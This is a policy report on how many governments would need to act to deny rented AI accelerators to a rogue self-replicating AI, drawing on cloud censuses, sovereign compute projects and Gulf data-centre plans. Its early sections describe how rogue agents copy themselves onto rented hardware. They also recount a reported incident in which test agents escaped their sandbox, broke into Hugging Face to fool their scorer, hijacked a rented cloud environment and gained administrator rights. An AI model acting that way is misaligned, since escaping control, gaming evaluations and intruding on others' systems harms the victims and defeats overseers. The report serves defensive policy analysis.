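# National AI Compute Programmes and the Number of Governments Needed to Deny Compute to a Rogue AI

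## How compute denial works and why the number of governments matters

Compute denial is a coordinated effort to stop a rogue AI agent from renting or using accelerators, the chips that do the calculations for modern AI. A rogue AI agent is an AI system that runs outside the control of its developer or user and acts to keep itself running. Compute denial relies on the fact that such a system cannot run without suitable hardware. Some company or public body operates that hardware, and some government has legal authority over that operator or the place where the machines are. How hard compute denial would be in practice depends a good deal on how many governments have this authority.

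### Accelerators and the companies that rent them out

Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first designed to draw images and can do a very large number of multiplications at once. An AI model consists mainly of its weights, often hundreds of billions of numbers set during training. To produce each word of an answer, the machine has to multiply by a large part of those numbers, so it needs fast arithmetic and enough memory close to the chip to hold the weights. An ordinary server processor can do the same calculations, but far more slowly. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often measure capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the performance of a single Nvidia H100 chip.

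Many users of accelerators rent them. A customer opens an account with a cloud company, provides a means of payment and usually some proof of identity, and picks a type of machine. The company's software then assigns a server or part of one, and the customer logs in over the internet, possibly from another continent. Small customers pay by the hour, while large AI developers sign contracts that run for years. The company or public body that runs the machines, called the operator, keeps administrative control throughout the rental, so it can suspend an account, end a running job or cut the power. Rentable capacity means the accelerators that outside customers can hire, as opposed to those that serve only their owner.

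A hyperscaler is one of the few very large cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, that sell every kind of computing. A neocloud is a smaller cloud company that mainly rents out accelerators. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS, IREN, CRWV At Risk?* names CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN as leading neoclouds. It reports that Nebius's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $582.3 million, up 454% on a year earlier, and that CoreWeave's roughly doubled to $2.58 billion. Either kind of cloud may involve several companies. One can own the building, another can own the servers, and a reseller can sell hours on the servers to people the operator never deals with.

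### Why a rogue AI agent would need accelerators

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an AI agent deploying a complete, functional replica of itself on other machines without human supervision. The replica includes the model weights, the application code and the software environment in which they run. All of that fits on ordinary disks, but without accelerators, a copy of a large model runs too slowly to be of much use.

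Larger models need more chips per copy. A model with 100 billion weights at one byte each takes up 100 gigabytes, and a standard H100 holds 80, so each copy needs at least two chips. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) similarly reports that mid-sized models run on one or two rented accelerators, while the most capable ones may need specialised infrastructure and substantially more hardware. Compute denial should therefore work better against a frontier system than against a smaller one.

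A developer can shut down an agent that runs on the developer's own machines. Moving to rented hardware would free the agent from that control. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, described this scenario in *Worries About an AI Internet Takeover Gain New Urgency Among Doomsday Scenarios* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by Gulf News. In his account, the system could get itself onto a cloud company's hardware and stay there, either because it pays for the service or because the paying customer does not know it is there.

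Identity checks have been one obstacle to an AI renting compute. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) cites an earlier test by Black and colleagues in which models could start up machines at cloud providers but fell short of full replication, and struggled especially with identity verification. That result is getting old, and it applies only to agents that rent, because an agent that breaks into someone else's account or servers does not need to open its own account.

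### The July 2026 intrusion and Sutskever's warning

No one had documented a population of rogue AI agents running on rented compute by late November 2026. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguishes AI systems that break into other people's computers, break out of their own confinement, escape fully, or infiltrate an organisation as insiders. He counts only the first two as having happened. Newer cases do not change this. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* describes an agent that hijacks exposed AI systems, but people built that agent to commit crimes.

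An intrusion in July 2026 made compute denial a practical matter. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents escaped the isolated test environment and reached the public internet starting July 8, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, counted roughly 1,200 agents on a message board that the agents had set up without permission. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how their test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. That is quite different from acting to keep themselves running, and the models ran in OpenAI's own research environment.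 But the agents also took over a small computing environment that a customer had rented from Modal, a cloud company, and used it as a relay. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne, who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, told the Associated Press that the incident was a case of negligence, not of a super-capable AI going rogue. He may be right, but the steps for stopping such a system on rented machines would still be the same.

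In September 2026 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and of Safe Superintelligence, linked the affair to rented accelerators. "Neoclouds have limited cybersecurity," he wrote on X, predicting that the next agents to go rogue successfully would try to take over a neocloud to run more copies of themselves. His short post gave no evidence for this, and Asianet Newsable notes that the companies have defences. Nebius, for example, has brought in the security firm CrowdStrike. Still, a neocloud is an obvious target because it has many accelerators under one set of administrative controls.

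### The steps of compute denial

If an agent gains access to accelerators at a company unconnected to its developer, someone first has to notice. That could be the operator, a victim of the agent's activity, or a developer who finds that its weights have leaked. Detection came late in the July intrusion into Hugging Face. OpenAI had an alert about suspicious scanning inside its research network on June 27, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. The alert that led to the discovery came on July 19, six days after the intrusion had ended. False alarms also waste time. When outages hit Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration and JPMorgan Chase in November 2026, the US homeland security secretary passed on a contact's suspicion that a superintelligence might be responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that the causes were a router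 installation, a software bug and a network-capacity problem. Investigators need the operator's logs to tell an agent from a fault, and to get them they need the operator's consent or legal power over it.

A victim can detect an attack without learning where the attacker runs. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), Hugging Face went to the local police before it knew whose models were responsible. It found out on July 20, when OpenAI's staff discovered Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had left with an outside storage service. The two companies compared notes and found that they had the same stolen credentials and that an OpenAI hostname appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. Both companies wanted to identify the source and were free to share what they knew. If the attacker ran on rented accelerators, investigators would have to trace an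 internet address to an operator, perhaps through a reseller, and then to a customer account. Each company along the way may need its own government's approval to give its records to a foreign government.

Once investigators have identified the machines, an authority orders or asks the operator to stop the work. Anyone can ask, and an operator whose contract forbids such use can usually suspend the customer without waiting for an order. An order requires jurisdiction, which lies mainly with the host government, where the machines are located, and the operator's home government, where the company has its headquarters. The host government can send officials to the building. The home government can put legal pressure on the people who run the company, even when the machines are abroad. If an American company runs a data centre in Norway, both the American and Norwegian governments can order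 it to stop. If a Norwegian company runs it, Norway is both host and home. A government that is neither, such as that of the country under attack, can only ask.

Laws that bind developers do not fill this gap. After the July intrusion, two members of the US House of Representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* would require large developers to have the technical means to throttle their systems. In July the developer also controlled the machines, but when an agent runs on someone else's accelerators, the operator of those accelerators has to act.

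The operator then has to comply, which ordinarily takes minutes, since it can suspend the account and give the machines to the next customer. Shutdown was harder in July. By July 19, agents had gained administrator rights over one of OpenAI's own computing clusters, which the company then had to start rebuilding. It reported that all workloads of the model family concerned were shut down by July 23, but then found another saved version still in light use, which it shut down on July 29. OpenAI had strong reasons to act quickly and didn't need anyone's permission. A neocloud that had lost control of its machines in the same way might need outside help, possibly from officials with the power to enter the site.

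Finally, other operators have to refuse new rentals to the agent. Stopping one copy achieves little if another copy has an account somewhere else within the hour. So someone must send every operator a description of what to look for and have a way of dealing with operators that ignore it, but no body has authority over all of them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes a similar point about agents that copy themselves, obtain compute and evade shutdown. It argues that once a population of such agents is loose, no party can enforce a shutdown everywhere, because no authority can convene everyone concerned.

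### What each extra government adds

One willing government may be enough to deny a rogue AI the compute in a single building. Refusal elsewhere has to hold in many places at the same time, which becomes harder as more governments are needed. Suppose, for illustration, that each government whose help is necessary has a 0.9 probability of acting within a day, independently of the others. The chance that all of them act in time is then 0.9 to the power of the number of governments, which is 73% for three, 35% for ten and 12% for twenty. Real governments watch one another and would tend to move together, so the joint odds would be better than this for the same individual odds, but they would still fall with every government added.

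Not every government has to act, however. The minimum coalition is the smallest set of governments whose combined authority covers a chosen share of capacity, and a few governments may cover most of it. The share needs to be chosen carefully because the agent needs only what is left over. In a hypothetical world with a million H100-equivalents of rentable capacity, a coalition that covers 95% would leave 50,000, enough for 6,250 copies of a model that needs eight per copy. The last few per cent could matter a lot, even though in practice the coalition would know where to look and the agent would have to outbid or push out the customers already using most of that capacity.

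Some hardware also falls outside any rental rule. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, considers it very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on a cluster that nobody monitors. If so, compute denial would limit the number of copies and gain time, but it might not end the threat. Governments might still want it, because closing cloud accounts is far milder than other measures the paper mentions. For the case of a dangerous self-copying system on the loose, the paper cites a RAND report that explores high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and an attempt to shut down the internet's global infrastructure.

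### Sovereign AI projects

The number of governments with accelerators on their territory depends partly on policy. A sovereign AI project is a government-backed AI project tied to national strategic interests and supported by material public investment, and many such projects pay for domestic data centres. Governments want systems for defence and public administration that no foreign company can read or switch off. They also hope for investment, skilled jobs and a domestic industry that keeps some of its AI spending at home. Some have a cultural motive as well, because foreign models trained on very little text in the national language may handle that language, the law and local history badly. Much of the motivation is a desire for independence from the United States and China, where most of the leading AI developers and the largest cloud companies are based. A government that rents everything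 from these companies is exposed to export controls, sanctions or a change of policy by either country.

These motives can conflict with compute denial. A country that builds its own data centre so that nobody abroad can switch it off also removes one way for a coalition to stop those machines without its help. But a new data centre need not have this effect. If a hyperscaler runs it, the hyperscaler's home government keeps its authority and the host government gains some, so either could have the machines stopped. If a public body runs it and admits only researchers it knows, a rogue AI agent may be able to rent little there. The number of host countries can therefore grow faster than the number of governments that would have to act, so it is unclear whether spreading accelerators over more countries makes denial harder, or by how much.

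## How many countries host accelerators, and how much each holds

The largest cloud companies rent out accelerators in about 33 countries. Two of those countries, the United States and China, held roughly 90% of the computing power that researchers could locate in 2025. The country count doesn't show how many chips each country has, and the 90% figure comes from a sample covering at most a fifth of the world's capacity. Nobody has published a complete list of accelerators by country, so researchers piece together estimates from cloud companies' service listings, government announcements and chip sales records.

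### Countries where the large clouds rent out accelerators

A customer renting a machine from a large cloud company must choose a cloud region, which is a cluster of linked data centres named after a nearby city. The company publicly lists which chips, including accelerators, it offers in each region. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) used these lists to make the first census of this kind. It covered three American hyperscalers (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and three Chinese ones (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent), and recorded which of five Nvidia chip types each region offered in October 2023.

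Researchers found 187 cloud regions in 39 countries, counting Hong Kong separately from mainland China. Only 101 of the regions, in 30 countries, offered any of the accelerators they checked for. China had 27 of these and the United States 22, almost as many as the other 28 countries combined.

The census sorts countries by what their chips are good for. "Compute North" countries have chips suited to training new models, which in 2023 meant Nvidia's A100 (launched in 2020) or H100. "Compute South" countries have only the V100 from 2017, which is more useful for running existing models. "Compute Desert" countries have no accelerators in the public cloud. Most of the world is in this group, including nine countries that had cloud regions with only ordinary servers or other chips.

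| Group | Economies with cloud regions, October 2023 |
|---|---|
| Compute North (17) | Australia, Canada, China, France, Germany, Hong Kong, India, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Sweden, United Kingdom, United States |
| Compute South (13) | Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Indonesia, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan, Thailand, Turkey |
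| Compute Desert (9) | Bahrain, Belgium, Finland, Norway, Philippines, Poland, Qatar, Spain, United Arab Emirates |

The line between North and South matters a lot to a government that wants its own companies to train models. It matters less for compute denial, because a rogue AI agent is already trained and only has to run. A 100-gigabyte model that fits on two H100s would need at least four 32-gigabyte V100s and would run more slowly on them, but it would still run. A coalition therefore could not ignore a country just because its chips were old, so the relevant number of hosts in October 2023 was closer to 30 than to 17.

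The method's main weakness is that a menu shows which chips are on offer but not how many there are. Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed ten experts, three of them from hyperscalers, and none would or could give quantities. The interviewees generally agreed that a region in the United States was likely to have more of any given chip than a region elsewhere, and that some regions had so few chips that only a limited number of customers could use them. The census also left out Google's own AI chips, smaller cloud companies, private clusters and government machines.

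*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) repeated the exercise with nine companies that had about 70% of the global cloud market, adding three European ones, Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, the study counted 225 regions, of which 132, in 33 countries, had accelerators. Twenty-four of those countries had chips suited to training, and the other nine had only chips suited to running models. The United States had 26 of the 132 regions, China 22, the European Union 27 and all other countries 57.

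The two censuses suggest that the biggest clouds rented out accelerators in about thirty countries in both years, and in somewhat more places within them in the later year. They don't establish that exactly three countries joined after 2023, because the researchers changed the list of companies and some hosts dropped out. The earlier census found accelerators in Argentina, Chile and Peru, while the later one found Brazil to be the only host in South America. The clouds may have retired their old V100s in those three countries, or the researchers may have changed which chips they counted. The European Union's total rose from 11 regions to 27, probably in part because the researchers added European companies.

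Hawkins and colleagues also suggest three ways to decide which country "has" compute: by the territory where the data centres stand, by the nationality of the companies that own them, and by the nationality of the companies that supply the accelerators. If Microsoft owns a data centre in Sweden and fills it with Nvidia chips, the compute is Swedish by territory but American by ownership and by supplier.

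ITPro quotes the paper as finding that only the United States, China and "a handful of European countries" had both data centres on their soil and domestic companies operating them. Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, a chart based on the same research, lists domestic chip suppliers only in the United States and China, and attributes more than 95% of accelerators to American chipmakers. For compute denial, this means that 33 host governments had some authority over the machines in the census, as did the much smaller number of governments whose companies operated them. The paper cautions that local clouds outside the nine companies it covered might change these findings, and national programmes often pay for such clouds.

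The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has since adopted the method. OECD's *AI compute* describes an automated version that queries the cloud companies' systems and works with availability zones, which are smaller than regions. It sorts chips by whether they can train a model, adapt one or only run one. It covers Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Exoscale, Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba, with Huawei, Oracle and CoreWeave to follow in later updates. Until then, the tracker will miss a lot of the capacity that matters here, because CoreWeave is a leading neocloud and Sutskever thought a rogue agent would go after neoclouds. The automated version still can't show how many chips are in a zone.

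### Government projects

*The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), covers 185 government-backed projects outside the United States and China, with data to June 2026. About 109 of them (59%) are infrastructure, 32% are AI models and 9% are datasets. Infrastructure projects are multiplying fastest, and governments announced more of them in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024.

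CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), a methodology memo, sets out the criteria for including a project. A project needs a documented government commitment, such as a law, contract or memorandum of understanding; a material contribution, such as money, land or a tax credit; and an explicit national purpose. The computing hardware must be in the country, or in the region for a programme that several countries share. Where the budget is public, the government's share must be at least $2 million for infrastructure, or $250,000 for a model or dataset. CNAS set these minimums low to avoid excluding poorer countries, so the projects vary greatly in size. The entries include a group of 112 accelerators at a supercomputing centre in Montpellier and a University of Cape Town facility with a grant of about $4.2 million.

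Counting projects doesn't establish how many countries host accelerators, let alone how many chips they hold, because one country can have a dozen projects and some infrastructure projects only subsidise access to existing machines. CNAS also assigns each project a status. "Announced" means there is a formal commitment but no active tender, and "in procurement" means the government is choosing suppliers or has set aside funds. "In development" means work is under way, and "operational" means at least part of the service is available. The jump in early 2026 was in announcements, so it is good evidence that more governments want accelerators at home but weak evidence that many more of them have any running yet.

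Disclosed spending is far more concentrated among countries than projects are. According to CNAS, the ten largest spenders account for about 90% of it, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Japan alone for nearly two thirds. Outside the top ten, a country's total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars. These totals combine roadmaps, signals of intent, signed contracts, approved budgets and money already spent, because CNAS's source documents don't consistently distinguish them. A government that has only announced a large plan can therefore rank above one that has already built something.

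Even for a running project, the budget is a poor guide to the number of chips. The index lists the Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud, which Oracle operates, with a budget of $3.54 billion and more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell accelerators. That is up to $885,000 per chip, compared with about $236,000 for the machine in Montpellier, so most of the Abu Dhabi budget must go to something other than chips. The entry also shows how quickly a census goes out of date. The October 2023 census found no accelerators in the six hyperscalers' three UAE cloud regions, although it would have missed an Oracle site anyway.

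Between April and August 2026, the share of projects in the index with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37%, and such projects made up about half of those added since January. If a project really has no foreign operator, a coalition seeking a shutdown can ask only the host government. The 37% figure probably overstates the share without foreign partners, because CNAS counts chip and server makers as partners and finds it hard to imagine any sovereign compute project outside China that does without American technology. Some of these projects presumably use foreign suppliers that they haven't named.

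### Shares of computing power

Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI development, has published the most widely used estimate of how much computing power each country has. It estimated that, as of May 2025, about three quarters of the performance of the world's accelerator clusters was in the United States, 15% was in China, and about 10% was in all other countries combined. Germany, Japan and France had only marginal shares, though they have long been strong in scientific supercomputing.

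Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) built the dataset behind these figures for *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. They searched company announcements, existing lists of supercomputers and other public sources for large machines, then looked up the number and type of chips in each. They calculated each machine's performance by multiplying its number of chips by the manufacturer's stated top speed per chip. They included a machine only if it had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading one when it started up. In March 2025 the leader was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, with 200,000 chips. A new machine therefore needed roughly 2,000 similar chips to be included, far more than the 112 accelerators in Montpellier. This threshold excludes many countries that host only small machines, but those machines are too small to change the national shares much.

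Pilz and colleagues estimate that they captured only 10–20% of the capacity that met their definition, which is a bigger worry. They believe the overall distribution is still broadly representative. That seems plausible for the ranking of the top two countries, but it is less reassuring for the small share held by all the others. A rounded estimate of 10% from such a small sample is compatible with a true share of either 7% or 13%, for example, and the higher figure would mean almost twice as much capacity outside the top two. Pilz and colleagues also note that a machine's location doesn't determine who uses it, since customers can reach many machines over the internet.

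There seems to be no newer estimate of the same kind. Epoch AI still showed the May 2025 shares in early December 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) used the American share in June 2026, and CNAS used the combined figure for the two countries in August. These all repeat a single estimate, so they don't make it more certain. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the world total has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, reaching 17.1 million H100-equivalents. If growth has continued at close to that rate, most of the accelerators running in late 2026 were installed after Epoch made its estimate.

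China's share may well be lower than 15% by now. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, uses Epoch's separate data on chip ownership. It estimates China's share at 11.5% by the chips' power draw, but only about 5% in H100-equivalents, because Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work. H100-equivalents are the better guide to how many copies of a model the chips could run. The gap from 15% may be partly real change and partly a difference in method, since Chinese companies can own chips outside China.

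About 1.7 million H100-equivalents, 10% of the 17.1 million total, are outside the United States and China. If no one else were using them, they could run more than 200,000 copies of a model that needs eight H100-equivalents per copy. The 10% and 17.1 million figures have different dates, so these estimates are accurate only to within a factor of two or so.

Plans distort estimates of capacity even more than estimates of spending. Epoch AI lists planned sites in the same table as existing ones, with a label to tell them apart. One planned site is the later phase of a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, due around 2030, which Epoch enters at 20 million H100-equivalents with a warning that the figure is very rough. Another chart on Voronoi places the UAE second in the world with more than 23 million H100-equivalents, which exceeds Stanford HAI's figure for the entire world. The chart's total almost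 certainly includes planned sites, because the two largest planned Emirati entries come to 22.5 million. Its figure for South Korea, 5.1 million, also matches a single cluster that Epoch lists as planned for 2028. Someone who relied on this ranking would conclude from data centres that don't exist yet that no coalition could succeed today without the UAE.

### Concentration of ownership

A few companies have come to own a larger share of the chips, even as governments have paid for data centres in more countries. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Epoch calculated these shares by tracking who acquires chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon, and converting the chips to H100-equivalents.

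The two trends are compatible, because the number of host countries can grow through small national sites that add little to the world total while the hyperscalers' largest campuses account for most new chips. A new host may also be a hyperscaler's customer, as Abu Dhabi is with Oracle, and then the operator is a company already under US jurisdiction. All five hyperscalers have their headquarters in the United States, so on paper the US government has authority over most of the world's accelerators, wherever they are.

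Epoch's figure of 71% covers all the chips that the five companies own, including those they keep for themselves, so it does not show how much rentable capacity is under American authority. Lehdonvirta and colleagues, for instance, treat Meta as an owner of private clusters and leave it out of their list of public clouds. Neoclouds rent out most of what they have. The five companies' share of the accelerators available to rent may therefore be quite a bit lower than their share of the total.

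The capacity that the five companies don't own also grew an estimated sixfold between the first quarter of 2024 and the end of 2025, although its share of the world total fell from 37% to 29%. This estimate assumes that the world total of 17.1 million H100-equivalents applies to the end of 2025 and that growth was steady at 3.3 times a year. The world would then have had about 2.1 million in the first quarter of 2024, and the amount owned by others would have risen from about 0.8 million to about 5 million. These other owners include Chinese companies, neoclouds, AI developers with their own data centres, and governments. Many of their machines are in the United States, so only some of this growth put accelerators under additional governments.

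Compute denial would need a table of rentable accelerators by country and operator, and no public source comes close to one. The cloud censuses show what is for hire without quantities, and Epoch's totals don't separate rentable accelerators from the rest. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues that the leading AI developers use less than half of the world's AI computing power but may take a much larger share within a few years. If they do so through long contracts, less will be available to other customers, although nobody publishes how much is available today. The Oxford work omits neoclouds, and secretive owners are hard to find with any method that starts from announcements. Customs records may help to find them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes a database, updated in November 2026, that combines these records with domestic production figures to estimate where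 chips end up. A government can get better data than any of these sources provide, at least for its own territory, by requiring operators there to report what they have.

### A forecast to 2031

In its default scenario, Europe 2031 projects that the United States will remain far ahead in 2031, with a little under 70% of the world's AI computing power. China would have about 15%, Europe slightly more than 5% and all other countries together about 11%. Europe 2031 measures computing power in gigawatts of data-centre capacity, and projects that the world total will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 in 2031. Growth would slow over that period because the machines that make advanced chips are in short supply.

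The European figure comes from a database of existing and announced AI data centres of 10 megawatts or more. By this count, Europe will have about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 and almost 21 in 2031. Its share rises from 5% to 8% in 2028 and then falls because other regions keep building. France would have 37% of the European total in 2031, and Norway and Germany 9% each. The forecast assumes that companies and governments mostly build what they have announced. The forecasters acknowledge that it may be too high, because some of these projects may fail, or too low, because it leaves out unannounced plans.

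The 11% forecast for other countries is less well supported. The forecasters list announced projects of a gigawatt or more: 5 gigawatts each in the UAE and India, 4 in South Korea, 3.6 in Canada, 3.5 in Saudi Arabia and 2.5 in Brazil. These add up to almost 24 gigawatts, while 11% of 370 gigawatts is about 41. The remaining 17 would have to come from smaller projects, including some the forecasters mention in Australia, Malaysia and Japan, and from projects not yet announced. If only the listed projects were built, the share would be about 6%. The forecasters also think that multi-gigawatt projects in these countries may be riskier than those in Europe or the United States.

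They also describe a more ambitious policy under which Europe's share would reach 15% in 2031. They don't expect this to raise the world total, because chipmakers already produce close to the maximum and the chips would otherwise go elsewhere. About nine percentage points would come from the American share. This matters for compute denial because it would move accelerators from one government's territory to those of several, although American companies would presumably still run many of them.

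In the default scenario, the United States and China would together have about 85% of capacity in 2031, not much less than in 2025, but other countries would have about 60 gigawatts, twice what the whole world had at the start of 2026. Counting only Europe's 21 gigawatts and the 24 on the list of large announced projects still gives 45. A coalition that could safely ignore a country with 1% of capacity in 2026 might not be able to in 2031, when 1% would be 3.7 gigawatts, nearly twice what the forecasters expect all of Europe to have at the end of 2026.

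## Campuses owned by state-linked companies: the Gulf states

In the Gulf, a state-linked company usually owns the AI data centre and hopes to sell much of the capacity abroad. American companies supply the chips and often run the machines. The Gulf state provides money, land and cheap electricity, but it can't make advanced chips, so it needs American suppliers and the US government's permission to buy from them. Whether an American or a local company runs the machines at each site matters a lot for compute denial.

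### The United Arab Emirates

Most of the UAE's plans involve G42, an AI company. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls it, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. CoinGape's *UAE’s Top AI Firm G42 Considers Selling Majority Stake to US Companies* lists outside shareholders including the American investment firm Silver Lake, the Abu Dhabi state fund Mubadala, and Microsoft, which has a $1.5 billion minority stake and a board seat.

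G42's cloud arm, Core42, sells cloud computing and AI infrastructure to governments, companies and research institutions. Another G42 company, Khazna Data Centers, constructs and runs the buildings. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, was an early investor in Stargate, the American data-centre venture of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle, according to UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It also has a stake in a French campus. Investors like MGX presumably have no administrator access to the machines they help fund.

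Stargate UAE is a 1-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. It is the first phase of the UAE-US AI Campus, which has a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) points out that people often confuse the two, and this confusion also appears in cost estimates. Cabral's *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (2026) applies the minister's figure to all 5 gigawatts, while Reuters gives $30 billion for the first gigawatt alone. Reuters's account is more plausible, because $30 billion would hardly pay for the chips in 5 gigawatts.

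The first 200 megawatts were due in 2026, and it is unclear whether any of it is running. In May the UAE's ambassador to Washington said that the first advanced chips had arrived and that the 200 megawatts would come online "very soon" (Khaleej Times, *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE*, 2026). Khaleej Times' *Inside the UAE's $30 bn AI bet* (2026), a rather promotional article, gave the third quarter as the completion date. In August a Khazna executive said that his company had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings, was installing equipment inside them and would hand over capacity to customers by the end of the year (Khaleej Times, *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict*, 2026). In late October The National still described the 200 megawatts as expected and could not tell how far the work had got, so the third-quarter date had probably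 slipped. A handover by December would let customers start using the buildings, but some machines might still be off.

The Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud is much smaller, but CNAS lists it as operational. The emirate's Department of Government Enablement owns it, Oracle operates it on its own cloud platform, and Core42 and G42 provide the underlying infrastructure. Its roughly 4,000 accelerators serve government bodies and regulated industries, so an unknown foreign customer may not be able to rent much there.

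It is less clear who will use Stargate UAE. The ambassador said that the whole campus could serve about half the world's population, while Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, talked about connecting every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. The cluster would have a lot of rentable capacity if it rented whole servers to companies in dozens of countries, but little if it mostly ran OpenAI's models for their users.

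### Saudi Arabia

Humain, launched in May 2025, is Saudi Arabia's counterpart to G42. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, owns the company and that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs it. Humain plans to have about 3 gigawatts of data centres by 2030 and more than 6 by 2034.

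In November 2025 the US government let Humain buy 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, according to Semafor's *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive*. Humain then announced its first delivery of the newest Nvidia chips and said it wanted them running by the new year, according to the business magazine Amwal's *هُومَان تتسلم أول شحنة من أحدث رقاقات الذكاء الاصطناعي من NVIDIA*. By early September 2026 its cloud service was running on Nvidia's B300 systems for government and business customers, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle*. A second cluster, with AMD chips and Cisco networking, had also started, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (2026). Neither of the last two reports gives the number of chips.

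Ferreira reports in *Qualcomm's 2019-vintage AI100 chip finally scores a major deployment* that Humain also installed 1,024 older Qualcomm AI100 chips, which reportedly can't run models with more than 32 billion parameters. That limit is low by 2026 standards, but a rogue AI agent built on a small model could still use the chips.

In October 2026 Humain ordered up to 27,000 more Nvidia accelerators. About 6,000 of them, drawing 14 megawatts, were due to start arriving before the end of the year. The other 21,000, drawing 70 megawatts, are planned for mid-2027 and still depend on final agreements. The order works out to 2.3 to 3.3 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE would hold about 60,000 to 86,000 accelerators. That is at least 15 times half of Humain's planned B300 delivery and roughly 15 to 21 times the number in the Abu Dhabi cloud.

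Humain has named more foreign customers than Stargate UAE has. Luma AI, a Californian company that makes video models, told Semafor that it would start using Saudi capacity within weeks. Adobe has agreed to move some of its AI work there, and an unnamed American client is due to get 50 of the 70 megawatts planned for 2027. The neocloud Nebius has signed a preliminary agreement for up to 50 megawatts at Oxagon on the Red Sea coast. According to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026), Humain is developing that campus with the infrastructure company DataVolt, which will own and operate it.

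Humain's targets far exceed its known orders. EnterpriseAM reports a target of 1.7 gigawatts in 2027, about twenty times the power of the October order. In October, only the first 100 megawatts at Oxagon were under construction, with capacity due from the last quarter of 2027. Amwal describes plans for Amazon to install and manage up to 150,000 Nvidia chips in Riyadh, and for a site of more than 500 megawatts with Elon Musk's xAI. The 35,000 chips approved in November 2025 would cover less than a quarter of the Amazon plan alone.

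| Site | Owner | Operator | Chip supplier | Main customers | Status and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first 200 MW | G42 | Khazna (buildings); OpenAI and Oracle (machines) | Nvidia | Emirati agencies and companies, users abroad | Under construction, October 2026 |
| Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud | Abu Dhabi Department of Government Enablement | Oracle | Nvidia | Government, regulated industries | Operating, June 2026 |
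| Humain Cloud | Humain | Humain | Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm | Saudi agencies and companies, foreign companies such as Adobe | Operating, September 2026 |
| Oxagon, first 100 MW | DataVolt | DataVolt (site); probably Nebius (its own machines) | Not announced | Nebius, for up to half | Under construction, October 2026 |
| Amazon AI zone, Riyadh | Not announced | Amazon | Nvidia | Not announced | Announced, late 2025 |
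| xAI site, Saudi Arabia | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced | xAI | Announced, late 2025 |

### Attacks and changes of plan

The Iran war, which began in February 2026, has made the Gulf riskier for data centres. In March Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Reuters found that Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target in April. In October Mohsen Rezaei, a former commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, warned that data centres across the region could be targets if the conflict resumed.

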